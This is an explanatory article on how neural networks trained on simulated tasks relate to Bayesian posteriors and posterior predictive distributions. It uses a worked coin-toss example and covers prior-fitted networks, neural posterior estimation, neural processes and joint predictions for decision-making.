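# Predictive distributions and posteriors over latent tasks in neural networks, and which of them counts as belief

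## The posterior and the prediction it yields

In Bayesian statistics, a *posterior* gives the probability of each possible value of a hidden quantity, given the observations it helped produce. A *posterior predictive distribution* gives the probability of each possible next observation. Statisticians compute the prediction from the posterior, but engineers can train a neural network to output either one. Most such networks output only predictions, and how they relate to the posterior is not obvious.

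A network receives the results of 32 tosses of a coin, 5 of them heads, and returns 0.176 as the probability that the next toss will be heads. Does the network also have a belief about the coin itself, such as how biased it is, or only about the next toss?

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, ran much the same experiment on seven open-weight language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They showed each model up to 100 flips, asked it to predict the next one, and treated the probability it gave to heads as its estimate of the coin's bias. The estimates usually moved in the right direction, but those of smaller models moved too little and those of larger models often moved too far toward 0 or 1. Samanta and colleagues could score only this estimate because, as they note, nobody can recover a model's whole posterior over the bias from that one probability. Gupta, Corona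 and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, had reached a more favorable conclusion, that language models broadly update according to Bayes' rule and go wrong mainly because they start from a poor prior. A prior is a distribution over the coin's bias, so this explanation attributes more to the models than a probability for the next flip.

### One coin, worked through

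A *task* is one particular source of data, here one coin. The *latent task parameter*, written $\theta$, is the unobserved quantity that stays fixed within a sequence and determines how its observations arise; for the coin it is the probability of heads on any toss. The *prior* is a distribution over $\theta$ before any data arrive, and the *likelihood* is the probability of the data for a given $\theta$. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the product so that it integrates to one, which gives the posterior:

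$$\pi(\theta \mid x_{1:n}) \propto \pi(\theta)\, p(x_{1:n} \mid \theta),$$

where $x_{1:n}$ stands for the first $n$ observations.

A uniform prior treats every bias $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally probable. Any particular sequence of 5 heads and 27 tails has likelihood $\theta^5(1-\theta)^{27}$, and because the prior is flat, the posterior has the same shape. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), and each head adds one to the first number while each tail adds one to the second, so the posterior is Beta(6, 28). Its mean is 6/34, or about 0.176, and its standard deviation is about 0.064. Roughly 95 percent of its probability lies between 0.07 and 0.32. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) gave these counts to a small transformer in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*

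To predict toss 33, one takes the probability of heads under each possible bias and averages, weighting each bias by the posterior. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, give the rule for any kind of data, which for observations that are independent once $\theta$ is fixed reads

$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}) = \int p(x_{n+1} \mid \theta)\, d\pi(\theta \mid x_{1:n}).$$

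For the coin, the probability of heads given $\theta$ is $\theta$, so the integral equals the posterior mean, 6/34 or about 0.176. A statistician who instead used the single best-fitting bias, 5/32 or about 0.156, would ignore the uncertainty in that estimate.

The prediction is a single number, 0.176, while the posterior is a curve over values of $\theta$. We can use the curve to work out, for example, that the chance of this coin favouring heads is about 3 in 100,000, which we couldn't do from 0.176 alone. The prediction is a single number only because the data are yes-or-no. If the task produced temperatures, the predictive distribution would be a curve over temperatures, and the posterior would still be a curve over values of $\theta$.

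### Many tosses, and two kinds of uncertainty

The calculation did not use the order of the tosses. A sequence is *exchangeable* if reordering its observations does not change its probability, and tosses of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias $\theta$ are exchangeable. For anyone who does not know the bias, the tosses are not independent, because each one carries information about $\theta$ and hence about the next toss. Fortini and Petrone stress that exchangeability describes the information an agent has, not a physical mechanism. When someone draws balls from an urn of unknown composition, the composition is fixed, and nobody drew it at random from a prior. Networks trained on simulated tasks are unusual because a program does draw a fresh $\theta$ from the prior for every training sequence, so the prior describes how the training data were generated and not just someone's uncertainty.

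The 0.176 comes from a *one-step prediction*, the predictive distribution for the next observation after a given context. *The Neural Testbed* (2021), which compares learning methods on how well they predict, calls predictions of a single outcome "marginal". A *joint prediction* is a single distribution over several future observations, including how they depend on one another. The probability that tosses 33 and 34 both come up heads is 6/34 × 7/35, about 0.0353, because a head on toss 33 would raise the probability of heads on toss 34 to 7/35, or 0.2. If the coin were known to have a bias of 6/34, a head on toss 33 would not change the probability for toss 34, and two heads would have probability 0.0311.

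The *predictive rule* is the function from every possible context to a one-step prediction. For the uniform prior, it gives the probability of heads after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses as $(h+1)/(n+2)$. Multiplying the one-step predictions along a sequence, as with the two heads above, gives the probability of the whole sequence, so a predictive rule determines a unique probability law over all sequences. It therefore contains much more information than any single prediction. For exchangeable sequences, it also determines a prior and a posterior, by de Finetti's theorem.

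*Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty that more data from the task would remove. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is the randomness that would remain even for someone who knew $\theta$. The coin has both, and one way to separate them is by variance. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the variance of toss 33 is about 0.145. Of this, 0.141 is the average variance of a toss given $\theta$, which is aleatoric, and 0.004 is the variance of $\theta$ under the posterior, which is epistemic. The epistemic share is 1/35 of the total, down from a third before the first toss.

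None of this shows in the prediction, because the integral has "averaged out" the epistemic part, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) put it in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They find variance an imperfect measure of uncertainty, and warn that the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the setting. Two classes of object may overlap on one measured feature but separate cleanly once a second is added, in which case what looked like irreducible randomness was partly due to a missing measurement.

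### Where the tosses go in a transformer

A *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, turns each item of its input into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes numbers from different positions, so the list at toss 32 can depend on all the earlier tosses. These intermediate numbers are the network's *activations*, and a final step converts them into a prediction. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026), for example, linear maps turn the activations at each position into the parameters of a predictive distribution.

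The *weights* are the numbers that govern all these operations. Training sets them and they stay fixed afterwards, so a new run of tosses changes the activations but not the weights. Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, describes this as in-context learning, in which the network learns from the data in its input without updating its weights.

Aswadi and colleagues use the name *Bayes-filtered transformer* for a transformer trained on sequences generated by drawing a task from a prior and then drawing observations from that task. With unlimited data, enough capacity and perfect training, its output would equal the posterior predictive distribution. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the network approximates the map from inputs to outputs that Bayes' rule would define, without explicitly running Bayes' rule over a written-down prior.

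Actual networks also differ from the ideal prediction, sometimes on very easy inputs. In *Position*, Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025) show that the original architecture for prior-fitted networks, which learn to predict from artificial datasets, fails on a coin that has come up heads every time. After $n$ heads in $n$ tosses, the correct probability of heads on the next toss is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, so the network would have to count the tosses. This type of transformer counts identical items poorly when their positions aren't marked.

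Much work in Bayesian deep learning concerns a different posterior, the one over the network's weights given its training data. The posterior over the task is a distribution over which coin produced the tosses in the context, and it changes with every toss while the weights stay fixed.

### Explicit, encoded and implicit posteriors

Even with the weights out of the picture, "the network's posterior" is ambiguous, and the ambiguity causes real trouble.

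An *explicit posterior* is one that the network outputs or holds in a variable designed for it. Müller and colleagues describe an established method called neural posterior estimation. The training data pair each simulated dataset with the parameter that generated it, and the network learns to output a distribution over the parameter. Given the 32 tosses, such a network should return something close to the Beta(6, 28) curve. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) built transformers that produce samples from posteriors over latent variables, and they report that the samples are similar in quality to those from leading conventional methods.

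An *encoded posterior* is one that an observer can decode from a network's activations even though the network wasn't designed to represent it. Researchers usually decode it with a *probe*, a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from the activations. In the coin network, a probe might recover both the mean of 0.176 and the spread of 0.064 from the activations at toss 32, even though the network outputs only the mean. Aswadi and colleagues cite such an experiment by Adam Shai and co-workers, who trained a linear probe on a transformer's activations and recovered the posterior over the hidden state of a simple random process. Researchers need to know the correct posterior in advance, because it is the probe's training target. The probe also needs to be simple, since a powerful enough one could compute Beta(6, 28) itself from a bare record of the tosses.

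An *implicit posterior* is the posterior that the network's predictive rule determines mathematically, whether or not the network stores it. For example, a three-line program that counts heads and tosses and prints $(h+1)/(n+2)$ has no variable for $\theta$ and no curve in memory. Yet its predictions are exactly those of a Bayesian with a uniform prior, and no other prior would yield all of them. Its implicit posterior after the 32 tosses is therefore Beta(6, 28). One could compute this curve from the program's two counts, but the program never does.

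The coin experiment of Aswadi and colleagues recovers a posterior in this implicit sense. They had the trained transformer continue the 32 tosses many times, recorded the share of heads in each completed sequence, and found that the histogram closely matched Beta(6, 28). They used only the network's outputs, but they describe the result as the posterior the transformer has "internalized". Müller and colleagues likewise write that one can reach a prior-fitted network's "internal posterior representation" only through its predictions. Both phrases suggest that the network stores a posterior, which evidence from outputs cannot establish, as the three-line program shows.

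Not every network has an implicit posterior. For the coin, the theorem requires a predictive rule that makes sequences exchangeable, either exactly or at least in the long run, and a trained network only approximates such a rule. Nagler sees no reason to expect a prior-fitted network to behave like the predictive distribution of any prior on datasets larger than those it was trained on.

An explicit posterior and a network's predictions can also disagree. A network with two outputs can return a curve centred on 0.3 along with a next-toss probability of 0.176. Samanta and colleagues found a milder mismatch in language models. They gave the models a user's movie ratings and asked both which of four types the user belonged to and how that user would rate another movie. Larger models identified the type better, but their predicted ratings did not reliably improve to match. Part of the shortfall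 arises because the test gave the models only average ratings for each type, while the Bayesian benchmark used the full distributions.

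## Networks trained to predict and networks trained to infer the latent task

Whether a network returns predictions or a posterior depends mostly on what its designers hide from it during training. In both cases, a program draws a latent task parameter $\theta$ from a prior and then a dataset from that task. Designers train a *predictor network* to predict one hidden observation and an *inference network* to output a distribution over $\theta$. The two procedures are otherwise almost the same, and one short derivation covers both.

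### How a prior-fitted network learns

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) introduced prior-fitted networks in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*. These predictor networks work mostly on tables, where each row has an input $x$ (say, a patient's measurements) and a label $y$ (a diagnosis). One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw $\theta$ from the prior. It might be the weights of a small random neural network.
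2. Draw some inputs and use $\theta$ to generate their labels.
3. Hide the label of one row. Give the network the input $x$ of that row and all the other rows, $D$.
4. Take the network's output, a distribution $q(y \mid x, D)$ over possible labels, and compute the *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label.
5. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce the loss, throw the dataset away and start again.

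In practice, each training step uses many datasets, with several labels hidden in each. After training, the user feeds in a real dataset and gets a prediction from a single pass through the network.

A prior-fitted network needs only a program that can generate datasets from the prior. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a standard way to sample from a posterior, takes a long random walk through values of $\theta$ and has to compute the prior probability and the likelihood, up to a constant, at each one. In their 2025 position paper, Müller and colleagues give the example of TabPFN, a widely used network for tabular data. Its prior is over random graphs of causes and effects, with a random function at each node, and they consider the posterior over such graphs intractable for conventional methods.

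The program uses $\theta$ only to generate the data in step 2; $\theta$ is neither an input to the network nor a term in the loss. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) points out that because the loss depends on the sampled data but not on the sampled parameter, training averages over the parameter implicitly, without anyone having to compute the integral.

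### Why the best output is the posterior predictive distribution

Ortega and colleagues gave the argument for sequences of observations, and Müller and colleagues gave it in 2021 for datasets with inputs and labels. Write the expected loss of a network with output $q$ as

$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D,x,y \mid \theta}\big[-\log q(y \mid x, D)\big].$$

The term in brackets does not contain $\theta$, so we can average over $\theta$ first. What remains is an average over datasets, inputs and labels as they turn up in training, whatever task produced them. Among all the training cases that share a given $D$ and $x$, the hidden label follows $p(y \mid x, D)$, the posterior predictive distribution. Hence

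$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}_{D,x}\Big[-\sum_y p(y \mid x, D)\,\log q(y \mid x, D)\Big].$$

Adding and subtracting $\log p(y \mid x, D)$ inside the sum splits the loss into two parts:

$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}_{D,x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, D)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x, D)\big)\big] + C.$$

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$, is the extra log loss from predicting with $q$ when the outcomes follow $p$. It is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The constant $C$ is the average entropy of the posterior predictive distribution, which does not depend on the network. The loss is therefore lowest when $q$ equals the posterior predictive distribution for every context that training can produce.

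The coin example illustrates this numerically. In a very large set of training sequences from coins with uniformly distributed biases, the sequences that open with 5 heads in 32 tosses come from coins whose biases follow Beta(6, 28), and a fraction 6/34 of them continue with a head. The order of the tosses is irrelevant, so the network can do no better than to give the same probability $q$ of heads in all these cases. Its average loss is lowest at $q = 6/34$, where it is 0.4660 (using natural logarithms). A network that returned the observed frequency, 5/32, would have an average loss of 0.4675.

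In this context, the loss is only 0.0015 lower for the Bayesian answer than for plain counting, a difference of about a third of a percent. Earlier in the sequence the difference is much larger. After a single head, plain counting gives the next head a probability of 1, so a tail would make the loss infinite. Training corrects a mistake more strongly when it adds more to the loss or occurs more often.

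The derivation concerns the minimum of the loss and doesn't guarantee that training gets there. How close real networks come is an empirical matter.

### How close trained networks come

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues compared trained networks with Bayes-optimal agents on several prediction and gambling tasks and found that the two behaved alike. In 2021, Müller and colleagues tested prior-fitted networks on Gaussian processes, which are distributions over smooth functions for which exact predictions can be computed. The network's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and got closer as the number of training datasets grew.

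More recently, *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* reported a network whose predictions differed negligibly from the exact prediction in linear regression with eight inputs. An ordinary prior-fitted network has one prior fixed in its weights, but this one also takes as input 20 other datasets drawn from the same prior as the target task, so it can adjust to that prior. When the prior was outside the training range and the target task had little data, the network predicted better than an MCMC method that had to infer the prior from the same datasets. This means that the network was no longer computing what Bayes' rule prescribes for its training distribution.

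To *amortize* inference is to do the heavy computation once, in training, so that each new dataset needs only one pass through the network. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* that the evidence for these networks has been weak. Earlier comparisons used small datasets with few inputs, and the MCMC results meant as the standard were worse than the network's.

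A network's expected loss exceeds that of someone who knows each coin's bias by the sum of two errors. On toss 33, someone who knew the bias would average a loss of 0.452, while the exact posterior predictive distribution averages 0.466. The difference of 0.014 is *context error*, which even exact Bayesian inference incurs because 32 tosses leave the bias uncertain. Any loss beyond 0.466 is *amortization error*, the expected divergence from the derivation above. A network that predicted 5/32 would have an amortization error of 0.0015 in this context.

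Measuring amortization error requires the exact prediction or a very close approximation. This isn't feasible with priors like TabPFN's, because the latent includes a graph of varying size, some of whose variables never appear in the table. Hülskamp and colleagues therefore drew inputs from either a simple normal distribution or the generator of a current tabular prior, and produced binary labels with a small neural network with random weights. MCMC is feasible for this prior but takes a lot of compute. They ran 24 chains per task, each with 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps, and found that the predictions hardly improved beyond about 12 chains. They then trained versions of TabICLv2, a current network for tabular data, from scratch on the same prior and tested them with contexts of 4 to 4,096 rows.

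The MCMC reference still predicted slightly better than the network. With contexts of 1,024 rows or more, a tenth of the inputs accounted for over 80 percent of the total divergence between the two. These inputs lay near the boundary where the prediction switches from one label to the other. The MCMC chains also differ most from one another there, so for any single input it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the network's error.

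Overall, though, the network's error was clearly larger than the reference's. Its divergence from the pooled chains was 1.7 times that of a single chain at 64 rows and 5.5 times at 4,096 rows. At 4,096 rows, the network's prediction fell outside the range of all 24 chains for more than a third of inputs. When the training tables were mostly small, the two ratios rose to 3 and 11, as expected from a loss that gives little weight to rare contexts. The gap also widened when Hülskamp and colleagues scaled the inputs up by a factor of 1.5 to 3, which leaves the correct prediction rule unchanged but produces inputs that were rare in training.

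Checking calibration, a common test, would not have revealed any of this. A predictor is *calibrated* if, for example, events it gives a 70 percent probability happen 70 percent of the time. With 64 or more rows, the network was about as well calibrated as the reference. Calibration is an average over many cases, so a calibrated network can still differ from the posterior predictive distribution on particular inputs.

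### Networks with the same prior that disagree

Hülskamp and colleagues also trained several networks on the same prior, with different random starting weights and different simulated datasets. A prior has only one posterior predictive distribution, so if two of these networks disagree, at least one is wrong. If one gives the next toss a 0.16 chance of heads and another gives 0.19, their average, 0.175, is closer to 0.176 than either prediction. If both give 0.19, comparing them doesn't reveal the error. Hülskamp and colleagues show that the average amortization error of several networks equals the error of their averaged prediction plus a term that depends on how much they disagree. Disagreement therefore measures part of the error without any reference, but not the part the networks share.

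More training data did not remove the disagreement between networks. Beyond about 10,000 training datasets, the rate at which two small TabICLv2 networks chose different labels fell only from 9.1 to 7.6 percent, although the error due to limited training data kept shrinking. Making the network six times larger lowered the rate from 7.5 to 5.9 percent. These figures come from real tables, which the prior may not cover, so disagreement on them isn't purely amortization error, but simulated test data showed the same pattern. Averaging the predictions of eight full-size networks beat the average single network on all 51 real datasets in the benchmark.

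Researchers disagree about whether uncertainty in a prior-fitted network's weights matters. Hülskamp and colleagues report that Sandra Fortini and co-workers called it a "category error" to look for the network's uncertainty there, since the question is what can be learned about the task from the data. Hülskamp and colleagues answer that uncertainty about the task, which remains even if the predictor is perfect, is separate from uncertainty about which predictor the training happened to produce.

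### Hiding the latent instead of a label

Nothing in the derivation requires the hidden quantity to be a label. Log loss on any hidden quantity leads to the distribution of that quantity given what the network receives. Some researchers hide a causal effect, for instance. When they hide $\theta$ itself, the method is neural posterior estimation, and its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta, D}\big[-\log q(\theta \mid D)\big].$$

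By the same steps as before, this equals the expected divergence between the true posterior and the network's output, plus a constant. The simulation has already produced $\theta$, so obtaining the training target takes no extra work.

An inference network for the coin could output the two parameters of a Beta distribution. Its loss on one sequence would be the negative log of the density it assigns to the coin's true bias, and for sequences with 5 heads in 32 tosses the average loss is lowest at Beta(6, 28). If the network could output only normal distributions, the best one would have the correct mean and standard deviation but would put about 0.3 percent of its probability on biases below zero. A predictor for the coin avoids this problem because a single number, the probability of heads, specifies any distribution over heads and tails. Latent parameters often have many dimensions that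 depend on one another, so the choice of output family matters more for inference networks.

Reuter and colleagues avoid choosing a fixed family of distributions by training a network to turn random noise into samples of the latent. One part of their transformer processes the dataset, and another takes a point on the straight line between a random noise vector and the true latent and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the latent. Many latents are compatible with the same dataset, so the best prediction at each point is an average direction. Starting from fresh noise and following these directions step by step produces a sample from the approximate posterior. Training uses squared error instead of log loss, but both work because the latent that generated a simulated dataset is a sample from the posterior given that dataset.

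In their regression experiments, the program draws a set of coefficients and a noise variance for each dataset, but the network learns to output only the coefficients. Its posterior therefore averages over the noise variance, just as a predictor network averages over $\theta$. More generally, an inference network gives a posterior only over the latent variables its designers chose as targets.

One can get predictions from an inference network by drawing values of $\theta$ from its output and averaging the likelihood of the next observation over them, which is easy if one can compute the likelihood. Researchers can also extract uncertainty about the task from a prior-fitted network, but not from a single output.

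### Training without the true latent

Neural posterior estimation needs the true $\theta$ for every training dataset, and real datasets don't come with one. Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025) compare it with an alternative in *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence changes when its two arguments trade places. Neural posterior estimation minimises the *forward* version, which averages over the true posterior. The alternative minimises the *reverse* version, which averages over the network's own output:

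$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q(\cdot \mid D)}\big[\log q(\theta \mid D) - \log p(D, \theta)\big].$$

In this version the network outputs values of $\theta$, and the loss scores them by their prior probability and by how probable they make the data. For the coin, the network might output a bias of 0.2, and the loss would include the likelihood of 5 heads in 32 tosses at that bias. The designers must be able to compute the prior and the likelihood, but the datasets can come from any source.

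Mittal and colleagues tested both versions on problems ranging from estimating the mean of a Gaussian to nonlinear regression, and scored them by the predictions their posteriors implied. The two versions performed almost equally well on the mean of a 100-dimensional Gaussian. On one-dimensional nonlinear regression, a transformer with a flexible output family had a squared error of 16.1 with the forward version and 0.39 with the reverse version. Conventional sampling methods had errors between 0.31 and 0.37, and parameters drawn at random had an error of 65.9.

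This is probably because many different parameter settings of a nonlinear model can fit the data equally well. The forward version heavily penalises a network for leaving any of them out, so a network with limited flexibility also puts probability on the gaps between them, where nothing fits. Under the reverse version, the network can concentrate its probability on one good region. A network trained this way predicts well, but its explicit posterior may omit most of the parameter values that the data allow. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that a network's explicit posterior is correct.

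### Agents that infer their task

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions and learns from rewards. If each episode takes place in a task drawn at random, such as a maze with the goal in a new place, the agent has to find out which task it is in while it acts. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses *task inference* to mean computing the posterior over tasks from what the agent has seen so far. An agent that knows this posterior and its current state needs nothing else from the past to act optimally, as long as only the task is hidden from it.

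Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019) train the posterior directly in *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference*. A separate "belief network" takes the agent's history as input and is trained with log loss to output a distribution over task descriptions, such as the goal's location. This is neural posterior estimation applied to an agent's experience. The true description is needed only during training. Humplik and colleagues also tried weaker targets, including an index number for each training task and the action an expert on the task would have taken.

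Humplik and colleagues give the agent's *policy*, the part that chooses actions, the activations of the belief network's second-to-last layer rather than the posterior that the network outputs. They do this because the activations contain more information and the policy can easily compute the posterior from them if needed. In early experiments they gave the policy samples from the learned posterior, and it did worse.

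*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) gives the policy the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution over a short learned vector $m$, rather than over a known task description. A recurrent network computes them from the agent's states, actions and rewards so far. A second network, the decoder, takes a sample of $m$ and tries to predict the whole episode's states and rewards, including those still to come. The training objective favours accurate predictions and penalises large changes in the distribution from one step to the next. Since training uses no true value of $m$, the vector comes to represent whatever about the task helps the decoder predict.

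Zintgraf and colleagues compared agents on a small grid with a hidden goal. A Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible cells systematically and, from the second attempt, does as well as an agent that knew the goal from the start. The VariBAD agent reached that level on the third attempt. An agent that repeatedly sampled one goal position from its posterior and walked straight there took six attempts, partly because it kept revisiting cells. The sampling agent also had a posterior but used only one sample at a time, so the comparison shows the practical value of acting on the whole distribution.

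### Neural processes fall on both sides

Marta Garnelo and co-workers introduced *neural processes* in 2018, in two versions. Both take a set of example pairs and predict labels for new inputs. Müller and colleagues note in their position paper that prior-fitted networks usually meet the definition of a neural process too. They see a difference in emphasis, with neural processes typically learning from a fixed collection of real datasets and prior-fitted networks from simulated datasets that define a prior.

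The *conditional* version is a predictor network. It condenses the examples into a single deterministic summary vector, from which it computes a separate distribution for each new label. Its output is *factorized*, meaning that it treats the labels as independent given the examples. Even an ideal network of this kind gives two heads too low a probability when it predicts tosses 33 and 34 in one pass. A prior-fitted network has the same limitation, but adding the result of toss 33 to the context before predicting toss 34 avoids it.

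The *latent* version uses the examples to compute a distribution over a hidden variable $z$, draws one value of $z$, and predicts all the new labels from it. The labels therefore vary together from one draw to the next, which lets the network represent the dependence between tosses 33 and 34. The network also has an explicit posterior over $z$. But as Mittal and colleagues point out, $z$ is unstructured, and its distribution is not a posterior over the parameters of the likelihood.

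For the coin, $z$ might be the bias, the probability of tails, the logarithm of the odds, or some mixture of several numbers. With a suitable decoder, each of these gives the same predictions, so training on predictions cannot favour one over another. The same is true of $m$ in VariBAD. A researcher would have to work out how $z$ relates to the bias before finding out what such a network's posterior implies about the bias.

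### Asking one network for either

A network can also learn the joint distribution of data and latent. Gloeckler and co-workers proposed a transformer-based model for this in 2024, as cited by Reuter and colleagues. Both the posterior and the posterior predictive distribution follow from the joint distribution, so in principle such a network can provide either. A simple version for the coin would hide a toss in some training steps and the bias in others, and apply log loss to the prediction of whichever was hidden. At the minimum of the loss, the two distributions would be consistent under Bayes' rule, but away from the minimum they could be slightly inconsistent because each would have its own errors.

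| Type of network | What training supplies | What it outputs | What a user can ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-fitted network | Simulated datasets with some labels hidden, never $\theta$ | A distribution for each hidden label | The next observation |
| Neural posterior estimation | Simulated datasets, each with its true $\theta$ | A distribution over $\theta$, or samples from one | The chosen latent, and predictions if the likelihood is known |
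| Reverse-divergence estimator | Any datasets, with formulas for the prior and likelihood | A distribution over $\theta$ | The chosen latent, and predictions |
| Conditional neural process | Datasets, often real, with some labels hidden | A separate distribution for each label | Single observations |
| Latent neural process | Datasets, often real, with some labels hidden | A distribution over a learned variable, and labels for each draw of it | Several observations jointly, but not $\theta$ |
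| VariBAD | Episodes of states, actions and rewards, with no task description | A distribution over a learned variable, and an action | What to do next, but not $\theta$ |
| Joint model | Simulated datasets, each with its true $\theta$ | Distributions over data and $\theta$ | Either one |

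## What a single prediction leaves undetermined

Suppose one coin has come up heads once in 2 tosses, and another 5 times in 10. A perfectly trained predictor network with a uniform prior would give heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss of either coin. But the posterior for the first coin is Beta(2, 2), with a standard deviation of 0.22, and the posterior for the second is Beta(6, 6), with a standard deviation of 0.14.

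The outputs are the same because the one-step prediction for a coin is the posterior mean, and infinitely many distributions between 0 and 1 have a mean of 1/2. The same problem arises with more than two possible outcomes. A prediction over ten labels gives the average probability of each label under the posterior, but not how far the true probabilities might be from those averages.

A further toss separates the two coins. After another head, the prediction for the first coin rises to 3/5, or 0.600, while the prediction for the second rises only to 7/13, or 0.538. The probability of two heads running is therefore 0.300 for the first coin and 0.269 for the second. A coin known to be fair would give 0.250, and the excess over that figure is exactly the posterior variance:

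$$P(\text{two heads}) - P(\text{head})^2 = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] - \mathbb{E}[\theta]^2 = \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The variance is 0.050 for Beta(2, 2) and 0.019 for Beta(6, 6). A joint prediction for two tosses therefore determines the variance of the posterior as well as its mean.

### A fair coin and a coin with two identical sides

*The Neural Testbed* uses an extreme version of this example. One coin is known to be fair, and the other is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. The probability of heads on the first toss is 1/2 for both coins. Over two tosses, each of the four possible results has probability 1/4 with the fair coin. With the other coin, two heads and two tails each have probability 1/2, and a mixed result is impossible. The uncertainty about the fair coin is all aleatoric, so no number of tosses will reduce it, whereas one toss removes the uncertainty about the other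 coin, which is all epistemic.

This also happens with unbalanced coins. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) compares a coin that lands heads two thirds of the time with a coin that has two heads with probability 2/3 and two tails otherwise. For both coins, the probability of tails on the next toss is 1/3. The probability of ten tails in a row is 1 in 59,049 for the first coin and 1/3 for the second.

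Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, give the example of a drawing that might show a rabbit or a duck. A network predicting how a random person would label it gives each answer 50 percent. People may be split, or nearly everyone may agree on a label that the network has too little data to predict. One person's label would not change the prediction for the next person in the first case, but would nearly determine it in the second.

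Like a conditional neural process, an ordinary classifier treats the labels as independent, so it cannot express this difference. Osband and colleagues add a random input to the network, called an epistemic index. The network predicts all the labels with the index held at one value, and the joint prediction is the average over many values. For the drawing, positive values of the index might give "rabbit" and negative values "duck". The hidden variable of a latent neural process works similarly, but Osband and colleagues do not require the index to have a posterior or follow Bayes' rule.

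### When the difference changes what to do

Suppose each toss costs 0.55, each head pays 1, and a player may toss the same coin up to 10 times and stop at any point. With the fair coin, each toss loses 0.05 on average, so the best choice is not to play, which is worth 0.

With the coin that has two identical sides, the first toss also loses 0.05 on average. But if it lands heads, the player knows that the other nine tosses will too, and each of those earns 0.45. If it lands tails, the player stops. The game is therefore worth

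$$-0.05 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 9 \times 0.45 = 1.975.$$

Working backwards from the tenth toss gives the value of the game for the two posteriors in between.

| What the player knows about the bias | Probability of heads on the next toss | Probability of two heads running | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Beta(6, 6) | 0.5 | 0.269 | 0.014 |
| Beta(2, 2) | 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.294 |
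| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.500 | 1.975 |

A player who looked only at the first prediction would decline to play in all four cases. That would be correct if the rules allowed only one toss. The extra value comes from being able to learn from one toss before paying for the next.

Wen and colleagues make the same point with a choice among $K$ slot machines. All but the last pay out half the time, and the last pays out either always or never, with equal probability. The sensible plan is to try the last machine first and stay with it if it pays. But a player with only a one-step prediction for each machine has the same prediction for all of them, and needs on the order of $K$ attempts to find the one worth testing. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) points out that predicting two payouts together is enough to identify the last machine, since it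 is the only one that can't pay once and fail once.

Joint predictions can matter without any learning. In another example from Wen and colleagues, a service chooses two of four films to recommend to a user, who is equally likely to be either of two types. Two of the films are specialised, and each pleases almost every user of one type and almost none of the other. The other two are general films that each have a 73 percent chance of pleasing one type and a 50 percent chance of pleasing the other, with each film favouring a different type. Ranked individually, the general films come first, because each has a 62 percent chance of pleasing the user, compared with 50 percent for each specialised film. But a user of either type has a 13.5 percent chance of disliking both general films, and will almost certainly like one of the two specialised films.

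For a decision whose reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends on $\tau$ outcomes, Wen and colleagues prove that acting on an approximate joint prediction instead of the exact one lowers expected reward by at most $\sqrt{2d}$, where $d$ is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence of the approximate prediction from the exact one. No such guarantee holds for one-step predictions. Osband and colleagues show that a network can have a small loss on single outcomes and still lead to decisions no better than random guessing.

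Wen and colleagues also show how an agent could use joint predictions in place of a posterior. *Thompson sampling* is a standard strategy that draws one value of $\theta$ from the posterior and takes the action that would be best if it were true. Their version instead simulates $\tau$ outcomes for every action from the joint prediction, infers from these what the payout rates might be, and then acts on that. Over $T$ steps with $K$ actions, the expected shortfall against always taking the best action is at most

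$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}KT\log K} + \Big(\frac{K}{\sqrt{2\tau}} + \sqrt{2\epsilon}\Big)T.$$

The first term also applies to exact Thompson sampling. The others come from simulating only $\tau$ outcomes and from the error $\epsilon$ in the joint prediction. This guarantee is loose. With ten actions, the term in $\tau$ takes 5,000 simulated outcomes to fall to 0.1 per step, whereas two are enough for the slot machines above.

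### Marginal and joint predictions in the Neural Testbed

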